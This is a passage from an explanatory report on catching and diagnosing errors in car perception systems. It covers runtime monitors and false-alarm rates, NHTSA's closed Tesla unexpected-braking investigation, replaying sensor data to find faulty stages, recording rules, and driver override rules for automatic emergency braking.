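| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, cautious setting | 95% | 76% | 18% |
| Lidar, middle setting | 80% | 50% | 22% |
| Lidar, relaxed setting | 50% | 24% | 27% |
| Runway, flight position | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Runway, image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
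| Runway, internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Runway, all three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A random alarm would be right 15 percent of the time in the lidar test and 20 percent in the runway test. The two runway monitors that looked only at inputs barely beat this. The comparison is partly unfair because these monitors are meant to enforce the intended conditions, and an aircraft outside the approach shouldn't rely on the model even when the model is right. Alarms from the monitor of internal values were right much more often, but it missed four out of five errors.

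Dario and colleagues then damaged the images to imitate bad weather and faulty hardware. Under severe blur, the image-property monitor rejected every picture. The model had misread 62 percent of them, so the monitor caught every error but also discarded the 38 percent that the model had read correctly. Under medium blur resembling frosted glass, the same monitor caught only about 16 percent of the errors. So an input monitor can work very well against one kind of disturbance and hardly at all against another that looks similar to the human eye.

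Yatbaz and colleagues propose their monitor as one piece of evidence among several, and Dario and colleagues say theirs loses too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. Both groups worked with research models and recorded or synthetic data, so a manufacturer's monitor might do better. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without the kind of counts that the US regulator had to request from Tesla.

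### Why most alarms are false

Even a far better monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because wrong decisions are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is wrong, and a monitor catches 99 percent of errors while flagging only 1 percent of correct decisions. In a million decisions:

- 100 are wrong, and the monitor flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are correct, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct decisions flagged, then

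**Share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)**

The results of the two tests above look more favorable than this because errors made up 15 to 20 percent of their cases. If the lidar monitor kept its relaxed setting and the same detection and false-alarm rates on a road where one frame in 10,000 contained an error, only about one alarm in 4,800 would be real.

The absolute number of false alarms matters as well. A camera model that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 1 percent of those set off a false alarm, the driver would get 360 an hour, or one every ten seconds, and would soon ignore the warning or look for a way to turn it off.

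For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about the error rate, here one in 10,000. Requiring two monitors to flag the same decision can achieve this. If each has the rates above and their false alarms are independent, the pair flags 98 of the 100 errors and about 100 of the correct decisions. In practice, both monitors may react to the same harmless glare, and then requiring both helps much less. The runway test instead rejected an image when any monitor flagged it, which more than doubled the share of errors caught but also raised false alarms steeply. Waiting until an alarm has lasted for several frames also removes brief false alarms, but it takes time that may not be available in an emergency.

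How many false alarms people can accept depends on how disruptive each one is. Storing a few seconds of video for an engineer takes few resources, so a monitor whose alarms are 99 percent false can still be useful for collecting possible errors. If engineers review 10,098 clips and find 99 real errors, they have found errors at about a hundred times the rate they would by picking clips at random. An alarm that sounds in the cabin or automatically hands control to a fallback has to be right much more often.

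### Complaints across the fleet

Complaints are slow, but they provide evidence from all the cars in use, including evidence of faults that no engineer thought to build a check for. The US investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas (PE22002) shows what a regulator can do with complaints.

Complaints about Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y began to climb in November 2021, a few months after the company's move to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, the regulator had 99 by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, the day it opened the investigation. (The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354 complaints over nine months and an estimated 416,000 cars. The final population was 695,000, and the regulator did not explain either difference.)

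The complaints were similar. With adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving functions engaged, the car suddenly lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at motorway speed. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road, as the Accord's owner had. However, cruise control was slowing these Teslas, not automatic emergency braking, a separate function that sounds and displays a collision warning when it intervenes.

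Publicity affected the number of complaints. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that NHTSA received hundreds of complaints in February 2022 after a Washington Post article. The agency noted that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

The regulator asked Tesla for data in May 2022 and again in July 2024. Tesla's files held 25,731 reports, nearly 22 times the 1,182 that the regulator eventually received. Without duplicates, the two sets totaled about 25,900 reports, or 3.7 for every hundred cars. Each report covers an incident, so one car may account for several. A separate entry counts 3,547 unique vehicles but does not include which reports they come from. None of the reports involved a crash or an injury.

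The regulator was cautious about the cause. It found that Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is consistent with radar having prevented some of the camera's mistakes, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because Tesla may have changed other software in the same period. Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at unexpected slowing, in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

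The regulator closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, and required nothing of Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on 2 July. The regulator said it closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low: the cars stayed in their lanes, drivers typically pressed the accelerator, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

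The argument about the gap is reasonable for most traffic. If a car loses 20 miles per hour evenly over three seconds, the gap to a follower who keeps a steady speed shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 miles per hour, a follower two seconds behind starts with a gap of about 63 metres, but one half a second behind starts with less than 16 and is still closing at 20 miles per hour after the three seconds. With so many reports and no known collision, such cases were evidently rare, or the drivers behind reacted in time.

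### What complaint data can and cannot show

The Tesla complaints established that the problem was real, since thousands of people are unlikely to have invented the same one independently. Drivers described what they felt, under which conditions, and roughly when the problem began. Engineers can use such details to choose which recorded drives to replay and which software versions to compare.

The complaints could not show how often the cars braked wrongly. Their number equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and publicity changes that share. If complaints double after a newspaper article, the cars may be braking wrongly twice as often, or more owners may have learned where to complain. Neither the complaints nor the closing document includes the distance driven with cruise control on, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per mile.

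A fall in complaints is just as ambiguous. The 2022 updates may well have solved most of Tesla's problem, but owners may also have got used to the slowing, stopped using cruise control or given up reporting it. Comparing unexplained slowdowns per million miles across firmware versions, using the cars' own data, would have distinguished these explanations, but the regulator published no such comparison.

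Complaints are least useful for finding missed detections, as the two Tesla investigations illustrate. The regulator received 1,182 complaints about unneeded slowing and knew of no resulting crash. It received no complaints about the failure to detect poor visibility, and crash reports prompted that investigation instead. Of the nine crashes on its list, two came from Tesla and seven from the media or from reports filed under a standing order on crashes involving automated driving functions. These reports may be incomplete. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting.

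## Finding out which part of the chain was wrong

Complaints and alarms can show that a component makes mistakes, but engineers can't fix the problem until they know which part of the signal chain caused it. Retraining a model won't help if the camera is crooked. The most direct way to find the faulty part is to replay the event on a computer and replace one stage at a time until the error disappears. This works only if the device stores enough data to replay the event, and many devices don't.

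### Replaying the decision

Engineers first establish which software version and settings the device was using. In a car, the settings include the driver's choices, such as an early or late warning, and the calibration values for how the camera is mounted. If the car has received an update since the event, the engineers have to load the old version.

They then recover the sensor data from the seconds before the event and run it through that version. With nothing changed, the replay should produce the same braking command. If it doesn't, the version may be wrong, the recording may lack data from one of the sensors, or the data may have reached the software in a different order during the replay. For an adaptive component, engineers also need a copy of the model as it was at the time of the event.

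Once the replay reproduces the error, they replace the stages in turn.

| Stage | What engineers put in its place | Likely fault if the braking stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Images corrected for the camera's angle, or images from a sound camera at the same spot | Mounting, lens or dirt |
| Preprocessing | The raw images, processed by a reference program | Noise removal, exposure or cropping |
| Model | Objects and positions that a person has marked by hand | The trained model |
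| Threshold | The setting that the designers intended | Tuning |

A replay ends when the software issues a command, so the actuator needs a different check. Engineers compare the braking the software commanded with the braking the car recorded. If the car braked without a command, the fault is in the controller or the brakes.

Engineers should swap in correct values starting at the sensor and working towards the brakes, because a correct value inserted late in the chain hides every error before it.

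### A crooked camera that looks like a bad model

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a vehicle parked on the hard shoulder. The near side of the parked vehicle is 2.5 metres to the right of the moving car's centre line. The moving car extends 0.9 metres to each side of that line, so it will pass with 1.6 metres to spare.

But a workshop has replaced the windscreen, and the camera now points 2 degrees too far to the right. The software doesn't correct for this, so it places everything 2 degrees too far to the left. The sideways error is the distance multiplied by the tangent of 2 degrees, or about 3.5 centimetres per metre. At 60 metres, the error is 2.1 metres, so the parked vehicle seems to be only 0.4 metres from the centre line and directly in the way. It is 2.4 seconds ahead, and the car brakes because its threshold is 2.5 seconds. The sideways error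 shrinks as the car gets closer. At about 46 metres, the parked vehicle seems to move out of the way and the braking stops. The driver feels a jolt of about two-thirds of a second in an empty lane.

If an engineer starts with the model and replaces its answer with the parked vehicle's true position, the braking stops. The engineer may then wrongly conclude that the model needs retraining, even though it recognised the vehicle and found it in the right part of the image. If the engineer had started with the sensor and corrected the images by 2 degrees, the braking would have stopped without any change to the model.

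Changing the threshold to 1.5 seconds would also stop the braking, because the car would then react only within 37.5 metres, where the parked vehicle no longer seems to be in its path. That would hide the crooked camera and make the car brake later in real emergencies. So if changing a stage removes an error, that doesn't prove the stage was at fault. To check their conclusion, engineers can take a recording from a car with a correctly aligned camera and turn the images by 2 degrees. If the false braking appears, the camera angle is enough to cause it.

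Correcting the angle would change nothing if the car brakes at a shadow, as the 2021 Accord may have done. Engineers could brighten the shadow in the recorded images in one run and remove the bridge's radar echo in another. This would show which of the two set off the brakes, which the driver had no way of knowing.

FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* (2018) reports research by a US insurers' institute in which a misaligned camera in a Honda Civic caused problems with lane-departure warning and automatic braking. Misalignment can also prevent automatic braking rather than trigger it falsely. Tesla's *Forward-Facing Camera Pitch Adjustment* describes a recall of cars whose cameras might point too high or too low, which could make automatic emergency braking unavailable without alerting the driver. Tesla identified the affected cars from manufacturing records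 and from camera angles the cars had measured.

The number of affected cars can help identify which part was wrong. A misaligned camera usually affects single cars or a production batch, while a bad model or threshold is present in every car with that version. Ford's recall for a misaligned forward-facing camera covered 32 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V334* (2026), while Hyundai's recall for cautious braking software covered 421,078.

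The word "calibration" can be confusing because people use it for several different faults. Quartz (2026) attributed the Hyundai recall to a faulty software calibration in the front cameras, which a reader could take to mean a crooked lens, but Hyundai's own filing describes a tuning problem. In another recall, the camera and the brake module had been set for the wrong wheelbase (the distance between the axles), according to a document published by NHTSA. This could make emergency braking in a curve start late and be harsher, even if the cameras and the model had no faults.

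Software can look for misalignment while the car is driving. The method in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combines estimates of the misalignment angle over five seconds, leaves out the uncertain ones and corrects the lidar data to match the camera. The corrected data improved the detection of important objects. But *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) tested a detector of misalignment between camera and lidar and found that the detector missed some errors in the camera's internal geometry, such as its focal length. Recalibration can also be imperfect, so a car that has just left the workshop can still have a sensor fault.

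### How far to trust the swaps

The best evidence that swapping works comes from simulation, where the correct output is known at every stage. *MoDitector* (2025) searched for dangerous situations in which only one module of a self-driving system made errors, then reran them with that module's output replaced by the correct one. The danger disappeared in 89.2 percent of the cases attributed to perception, 89.3 percent of those attributed to prediction (where other vehicles will go), and all of those attributed to planning or control.

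These conditions were favourable. The search had selected cases with a single faulty module, and the simulated traffic could react when the car behaved differently. Even so, the swap failed to remove about a tenth of the dangers blamed on perception or prediction. The method counted only errors above a set tolerance in the last half-second, so smaller or earlier errors may have contributed. Recorded traffic cannot react, so a replay of a real drive is valid only until the swap changes the car's behaviour. It can show that the car would not have started to brake, but not what would have happened next.

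*MoDitector* also avoids blaming a module for errors in its input. It judges the planning module by whether the planned path hits any object that perception reported, regardless of what was on the road. If the path hits a vehicle that perception did not report, the error therefore counts against perception. It judges the control module by how closely the car followed the plan.

On the road, somebody has to supply the correct answers. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) used crowdworkers to correct the output of individual components in an image-captioning system. It found two difficulties that also apply to cars: the quality of one component can depend on another, and improving one component's output can make the final result worse. For example, if a camera reports every vehicle as 10 percent too close, engineers may have compensated by making the car brake slightly later. Fixing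 only the camera would then make the car brake too late. In such a case no single part is at fault, so engineers have to test swaps in combination. Five stages with one alternative each give 32 combinations.

When nobody knows the correct output, engineers can still check whether it changes as expected when they alter the input. If they mirror an image, for example, an obstacle detected on the left should appear on the right. *SETA* (2026) uses rules like this to estimate how much each module contributes to a system's inconsistencies, then divides each module's score by the total. If a module that finds railway tracks scored 3 and one that detects obstacles scored 1, their shares would be 75 and 25 percent. Engineers can use these shares to decide where to look first, but the shares come close to identifying the cause only if the rules are sound and cover enough of what the modules should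 do.

After engineers identify the faulty module, they still have to find the fault inside it. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fault in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, that made a car stay behind a nearly stationary vehicle instead of overtaking. The prediction module wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would get in the way, so the car's planning was reasonable given its input. The prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code and includes machine learning, but the fault was in a hand-written filter that discarded valid predictions for nearby vehicles, so retraining would not have fixed it.

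Zheng and colleagues built a tool in which language models examine the recorded outputs of all modules and then compare the suspected code with the design documents. It separates the original fault from errors that other modules passed on. In tests on real faults, its top five suspects included the faulty class (a unit of program code) 77.8 percent of the time. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that even experienced developers need a long time to follow a single recorded run, so the tool could save much work. But it needs the source code, the design documents and a recording of every module, which usually only the manufacturer has.

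### What the device must have stored

A full diagnosis requires the following records:

- the software version, settings and calibration values at the time of the event
- the raw sensor data from before the event, with exact times
- the output of each stage, so that engineers can see where the replay departs from the original
- the final command and what the device actually did

The first and last of these take up little space, but raw sensor data takes up a lot. A two-megapixel camera that stores 12 bits per pixel and takes 30 images a second produces 90 megabytes a second, or 324 gigabytes an hour. A car with eight such cameras would fill a two-terabyte drive in about 46 minutes. Compressed video is far smaller, but compression changes the pixels, so a model whose output was borderline on the original may give a different output on the copy.

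Designers therefore often let a device overwrite its data continuously and save a short segment only when something triggers a save. Thirty seconds from one camera would take 2.7 gigabytes. The choice of trigger determines which faults people can investigate. If only a crash triggers a save, no images remain when the car brakes for no reason and nearly causes a crash, or when it fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps aside. A button that lets the driver save the last half-minute would help people investigate false braking, at little cost.

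Privacy is the other reason to store little data. A car's cameras film pedestrians, number plates and front gardens, and a sensor in a home or office can record much more intimate things.

### Sensors that release only a label

A TinyML sensor can protect privacy by releasing only its model's answer, such as whether someone has entered a room and the light should switch on. If the image never leaves the sensor, nobody can leak it, sell it or use it for another purpose.

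A sensor that discards its images protects people who never had a chance to object. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors*, by Stewart, Moss and colleagues, gives good reasons to want this protection. Small sensors are hard to notice, so people often don't know that one is there. Even if every sensor carried a notice, nobody would have time to consider them all. Refusing doesn't fully protect people either, because companies can draw conclusions about them from data that others have agreed to share.

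If the sensor reports an empty room while a person is standing in it, the investigator has a wrong label and no recording to replay. The cause may be a dirty lens, a low battery (which can make sensor data less reliable), or a model that recognises some people less well than others. Stewart and colleagues warn that the limited resources on these chips also make it hard to test for bias once the sensor is in use.

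An investigator can still test the sensor from outside by placing known scenes in front of it and counting the wrong labels. If the sensor misses 2 percent of people in one group and 8 percent in another under the same lighting, the test shows unequal treatment but not its cause. The investigator can also replace the sensor with an identical new one. If the error remains, the fault probably lies in the design or the surroundings, and if it disappears, the old unit was probably defective. Neither test can recreate the original event.

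A maker could include a test mode that releases raw images, or store the last few seconds of images in encrypted form. Both weaken the privacy guarantee, because an attacker, or a maker who later wants the data, could use the same access as an investigator. Losing the evidence is acceptable for a light switch, but a short encrypted recording seems better for a sensor that stops a machine when a person comes near. If a miss goes unexplained, the next person could lose an arm.

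### Pictures with added or missing detail

Models in medical scanners and phone cameras produce pictures, and a mistake in one can look convincing. A magnetic resonance scanner takes a series of measurements, and a computer calculates the image from them. Taking every measurement is slow, so a faster scan may take only a quarter of them, and a trained model fills in the rest.

Suppose the scanner has measured only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, which is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, which is smooth tissue, or 9 and 1, which includes a bright spot. Both fit the measurement. A model trained mostly on smooth tissue will output 5 and 5, and a small lesion will disappear from the image. A model trained on other data might output 9 and 1 and add a spot that the patient doesn't have.

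If *x* is the true image, *A* the measuring process and *y* the measurements, then *y* = *Ax*. The scanner cannot detect any pattern *v* for which *Av* = 0, because *x* and *x* + *v* produce the same measurements. Whether the model includes such patterns in its image depends on its training.

An engineer who has the raw measurements can check the model's picture in two ways. The first is to rebuild the picture with a conventional method that uses no trained model. The result will be noisier or more blurred, but a detail that appears only in the model's version is suspect. The second is to calculate which measurements the model's picture would have produced and compare them with the real ones. A difference reveals an error, but the picture can still be wrong if they match, because an invisible pattern *v* passes this check. The only remedy for a doubtful spot may be another scan with more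 measurements.

These checks are possible only while the raw data exists. Hospitals usually archive the finished images, and the raw data takes up much more room, so a radiologist who doubts an old image may have no way to rebuild it.

Phone cameras merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen edges, and a model may add texture that the lens didn't resolve. A photographer who also saves a raw file can develop the picture again without most of this processing. But some phones' raw files already contain merged exposures, so they aren't always the sensor's original data.

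### Who has to keep records

Two fatal crashes in the US show how much an investigation depends on what a manufacturer chose to record. In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither car recorded any braking or steering before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes, and its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the evidence that remained.

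In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the module had failed to record. The data the car sent to Ford wirelessly ended five and a half minutes before the impact. In Philadelphia, the module kept very low-resolution forward camera images and two seconds of data from before the crash, during which the car travelled about 65 metres. A vehicle ahead had just swerved around the stopped cars, and the recording was too short to properly assess how the system had tracked that vehicle.

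Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, the NTSB and the police could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

Ford had not broken any recording rule, because none existed for these systems. US rules for event data recorders, the devices that save a car's speed and movements around a crash, don't cover automated driving functions or automatic braking. In 2024, NHTSA amended the rules to require 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, up from five seconds at two, but did not add any data about driver assistance. It planned a further amendment to cover driver assistance and dropped the plan in 2025.

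The NTSB recommends that new cars with partial automation record at least whether the system was available and engaged, whether it rejected an attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave, and any system faults. These records would have answered the most basic questions about both crashes. They would not have explained why the cars failed to respond to stationary vehicles, because the list includes neither camera images nor the objects the model detected.

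Event data recorders in new EU cars must also store the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems, according to the NTSB. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a separate recorder in cars that can keep their lane without the driver's supervision. It logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. This log helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but it doesn't provide the input needed for a replay.

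The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers industrial machines but generally not cars. As the text stood in May 2026, a machine must be able to show at any time which safety-related software it is running, so a plant engineer can complete the first step of a diagnosis. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of each new version of its safety software for five years after the upload. The regulation's one-year record of safety decisions would be more useful for finding a fault, but the regulation doesn't require one for a frozen model.

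The five-year log, like the one-year record, is only for national authorities, so a plant that wants to investigate its own machine should agree on access with the vendor or keep its own logs.

The EU's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), gives people who own or rent a connected product a right to the data it generates, either raw or after simple processing. The right doesn't cover information that a company has inferred from that data with complex algorithms, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The law also excludes pictures and other content that a user records, so it won't help a photographer get a phone's raw data.

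Under the European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025), a car's user is entitled to raw camera images and radar signals from before object detection, as well as fault codes and records of whether a function was active. The manufacturer doesn't have to share detected objects, risk assessments or emergency-braking data. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

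An owner whose car braked for no apparent reason could therefore ask for the images, which might prove that the road was empty. The owner could not demand the model's output, and without either the output or the software, no one can tell whether the camera, the model or the threshold was at fault. Independent repairers must at least get data as good as the manufacturer's own dealers receive, and the manufacturer can't make the owner buy a special tool to read the data.

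The Data Act also doesn't require anyone to store data. It covers only data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable. The European Commission confirms that this excludes data a car processes internally and deletes immediately, so a manufacturer whose cars discard every image after use has no images to hand over.

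## Overriding a car's automatic decision

When a car brakes at a shadow, the driver has only a second or two to respond, while engineers may need weeks to find out why it braked. Pressing the accelerator can cancel the braking, but most of the slowing may already have happened. Drivers who stop trusting automatic braking may prefer to switch it off, which European rules allow and a new US standard largely prevents.

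### What overrides each function

UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and vans in Europe and many other countries, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking. Any action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency is enough, such as flooring the accelerator or switching on an indicator. The regulation doesn't specify how far or how hard the driver must press the accelerator, so carmakers decide. They have good reason to require a firm press, as Toyota does, because a driver who hasn't noticed a stopped lorry may still be pressing the accelerator lightly, and that shouldn't release the brakes.

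The US will have its own rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the rule and the arguments about it. In the rule's tests for false braking, the driver releases the accelerator before the car reaches a harmless object, so the results won't show how hard a driver has to press the accelerator to cancel the braking.

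UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, limits the steering-wheel force a driver needs to override a lane-keeping system to 50 newtons. That is about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag, which most adults can do with one hand.

Speed assistance, which the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made compulsory in new cars, reacts when the car exceeds the speed limit. Depending on the model, it sounds a warning, makes the pedal vibrate or push back, or reduces power. The driver must always be able to go faster, so pressing the accelerator further overrides the system.

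Driving automation steers and controls speed continuously. With hands-on lane centring, the driver overrides the system by steering, and the 50-newton limit applies. For unsupervised lane keeping under UN Regulation No. 157, the carmaker sets how hard and for how long the driver must steer to override the system, so that a knee brushing the wheel doesn't return control to a driver who is reading. The driver can also override the system by braking harder than it does.

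| Function and rule | Driver's override | Force or pedal travel | Off switch | At the next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, UN No. 152 | Accelerator, indicator or another action | Carmaker decides | Allowed, with at least two deliberate actions | On |
| Emergency braking, FMVSS 127 | Usually accelerator or steering | Not part of the false-braking tests | No dedicated switch, except in police cars | On, with one off-road exception |
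| Emergency lane keeping, EU | Steering | At most 50 newtons | Allowed, with a sequence of actions | On |
| Speed assistance, EU | Accelerator | Driver must be able to exceed the limit | Allowed | On |
| Hands-on lane centring, UN No. 79 | Steering | At most 50 newtons | Yes | Varies |
| Unsupervised lane keeping, UN No. 157 | Steering or harder braking | Carmaker sets a threshold | Yes | Off |

The protective functions switch back on every time the car starts, so a driver can't turn one off in annoyance and forget about it for years. Unsupervised driving is off by default because it is safe only when a person has deliberately handed over control.

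### How much an override can still prevent

Suppose a car brakes for no reason and loses 15 miles per hour in 2 seconds, much like the Teslas in NHTSA's closed investigation. If it slows evenly, it loses 7.5 miles per hour every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and press the accelerator does so after the car has lost about 11 miles per hour, so the override can prevent only the last 4 or so, a quarter of the loss. A driver who reacts in one second can prevent half.

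A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is realistic for a surprised driver. In a 1986 experiment by Olson and Sivak, 64 people drove over the crest of a hill and unexpectedly came upon a piece of foam rubber in their lane. About 95 percent responded within 1.6 seconds. Drivers may take longer to respond to false braking, because they first have to decide whether the car is wrong. A driver using cruise control may also have a foot on the floor instead of the pedal.

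The override can still prevent a collision with the car behind. Suppose the following car keeps a steady speed, and the car in front regains its lost speed at 2 metres per second squared as soon as its driver presses the accelerator. If the driver overrides the braking after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres before the two speeds match again. If the driver waits until the braking ends, it shrinks by about 18 metres. At 70 miles per hour, a car half a second behind has a gap of just under 16 metres, so the override prevents a collision. A car a full second behind has 31 metres and avoids a collision either way, while a car 9 metres behind hits the car in front despite the override.

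Emergency braking can be much harder than this. NHTSA (2024), replying to carmakers who wanted the standard changed, describes a calculation by their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The Alliance assumed that braking reaches 0.9 g, or nine-tenths of the acceleration of gravity, within 0.3 seconds. A car braking this way loses about 27 miles per hour in 1.5 seconds, so a car travelling at 25 mph in town would stop before its driver could react.

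So an override prevents harm mainly when the braking is gentle, lasts several seconds, or is expected by the driver. The owner of the 2021 Accord knows which two bridges cause trouble and can approach them with a foot ready, which removes most of the reaction time. When the braking is hard, brief and unexpected, an override shortens it only slightly, and only a correction can prevent the harm.

A driver has little time to override a steering error. If a lane-keeping system wrongly pushes a car sideways at 1 metre per second squared, the car moves 1.1 metres in 1.5 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has only 0.9 metres on each side, so it would cross the line. A driver already holding the wheel can feel the pull and resist it much sooner than one driving hands-off. After half a second, the car has moved only about 12 centimetres.

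Overriding is risky when the car has detected a pedestrian whom the driver hasn't seen, because pressing the accelerator cancels necessary braking. A driver whose car has braked for the same shadow twenty times is likely to press the accelerator the next time too, even if a child is standing there.

### The US ban on an off switch

FMVSS 127 forbids carmakers from installing a control whose only purpose is to deactivate automatic emergency braking (AEB). They can let the car deactivate it automatically in situations such as when it is towing a trailer without brakes, which could jack-knife, or when a snowplough blocks the sensors. Police cars may have a switch to turn AEB off because officers sometimes deliberately drive into a suspect's car or escort others in tight formation. In every other case, AEB has to come back on at the next start, unless the driver had left the car in a low-range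 four-wheel-drive mode for slow off-road driving.

Several cities and the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety supported the ban because every driver who switches AEB off loses its protection. Carmakers, suppliers and dealers opposed it. The dealers' association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59 percent of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. The suppliers' association MEMA pointed out that many drivers can currently switch AEB off where objects or structures predictably trigger it, as in the Accord owner's case.

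NHTSA replied that an off switch is not the solution to the engineering problems of carmakers with poorer systems. This is a reasonable answer to a carmaker, which can improve its software before the standard takes effect. It doesn't help an owner whose car already brakes at a bridge and who may wait months or years for a correction, so the ban works well only if corrections arrive quickly.

The Alliance also warned that drivers who can't switch off AEB alone may switch off electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, if doing so also turns off AEB. They would then lose both protections. NHTSA answered that carmakers decide whether to link the two and whether to offer a stability-control switch. It added that AEB must turn back on the next time the car starts.

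The carmakers asked again after the final rule, listing unusual situations that included parades, bicycle races, racetracks and a roof-mounted canoe that overhangs the windscreen. NHTSA refused again, saying that a well-designed system can detect the canoe and deactivate itself. That may often be true, but a system that mistakes the canoe for an obstacle has failed to recognize it, and NHTSA's answer depends on that recognition.

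### How often drivers switch functions off

Volkswagen supplied the best evidence in this dispute, with data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe whose automatic emergency braking (AEB) met UN Regulation No. 152, which allows an off switch. Drivers switched AEB off on fewer than 0.005 percent of more than 12 million trips, or roughly 600 trips. Only 0.2 percent of the cars had AEB switched off more than ten times. Volkswagen and the Alliance argued that a switch used so rarely does little harm. NHTSA was not persuaded, because American roads and driving habits differ from European ones.

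NHTSA estimates that its automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard will save at least 362 lives a year. If drivers switched AEB off on 0.005 percent of trips, and those trips were as dangerous as any others, the loss would be roughly 0.02 lives a year, or one life in 55 years. If they switched it off on 1 percent of trips, the loss would be about 3.6 lives a year. The true losses would be higher, because the estimate covers only the improvement over the AEB that cars already have, and a driver who turns AEB off loses all of it. At 0.005 percent of trips, though, the loss would still be small even if it were several times 0.02 lives a year.

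Switching the system off takes two deliberate actions, and it comes back on each time the car starts. Both discourage casual use, so the data cannot show what drivers would do if the switch were easier to use. Volkswagen's figures also don't include the drivers' reasons. Some cars may have braked falsely, and other drivers may have been driving onto a ferry or into a car wash.

Drivers have turned off lane-keeping systems more often than emergency braking. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, published a study of 983 cars brought to dealerships for service. Systems that prevent frontal crashes were on in 93 percent of the cars, but lane systems were on in only 51 percent. Later IIHS checks found more of the lane systems switched on. A dealership check shows only whether a system was on that day, not why, but annoyance is a likely explanation.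 A lane system may react several times on an ordinary trip, whereas emergency braking may not act for months. If drivers turned off emergency braking as often as the lane systems in the 2018 study, the same calculation would give about 180 lives lost a year.

Frequent false activations are dangerous even when they cause no crash, because they encourage drivers to switch AEB off. The European compromise seems better for an owner with a faulty car, who can switch AEB off before the two bridges and know it will come back on at the next start. The US ban's one real advantage is that the carmaker can't answer a complaint by saying the owner can switch AEB off.

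### The tests for false braking

FMVSS 127 includes two tests in which automatic braking may add no more than 0.25 g to whatever braking the driver applies. In the first, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat in its lane, of the kind road workers put over trenches. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 2.5 centimetres thick. Some sensors have had trouble telling such plates from obstacles. In the second test, the car passes between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart in the neighbouring lanes.

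Volkswagen and Hyundai questioned whether the tests resemble real driving, and a suppliers' group warned that a carmaker could program a car to pass them. The Alliance and MEMA said that two scenarios reveal little about how often a car will brake falsely on the road. They are right, because neither test includes a shadow, a bridge or a reflection. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" but kept them to stop known weaknesses from returning. It also said that a car with excessive false activations may count as defective even if it passes.

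Consumer Reports wanted the limit to be zero because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. NHTSA kept the limit at 0.25 g, arguing that engineers can't easily distinguish very light braking from wind and tyre friction, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash. However, the limit applies only to peak braking, not to how long it lasts, so a car that brakes at just under 0.25 g for two seconds loses about 11 miles per hour and still passes. The car in the earlier example, which loses 15 miles per hour in two seconds, brakes at 0.34 g and fails.

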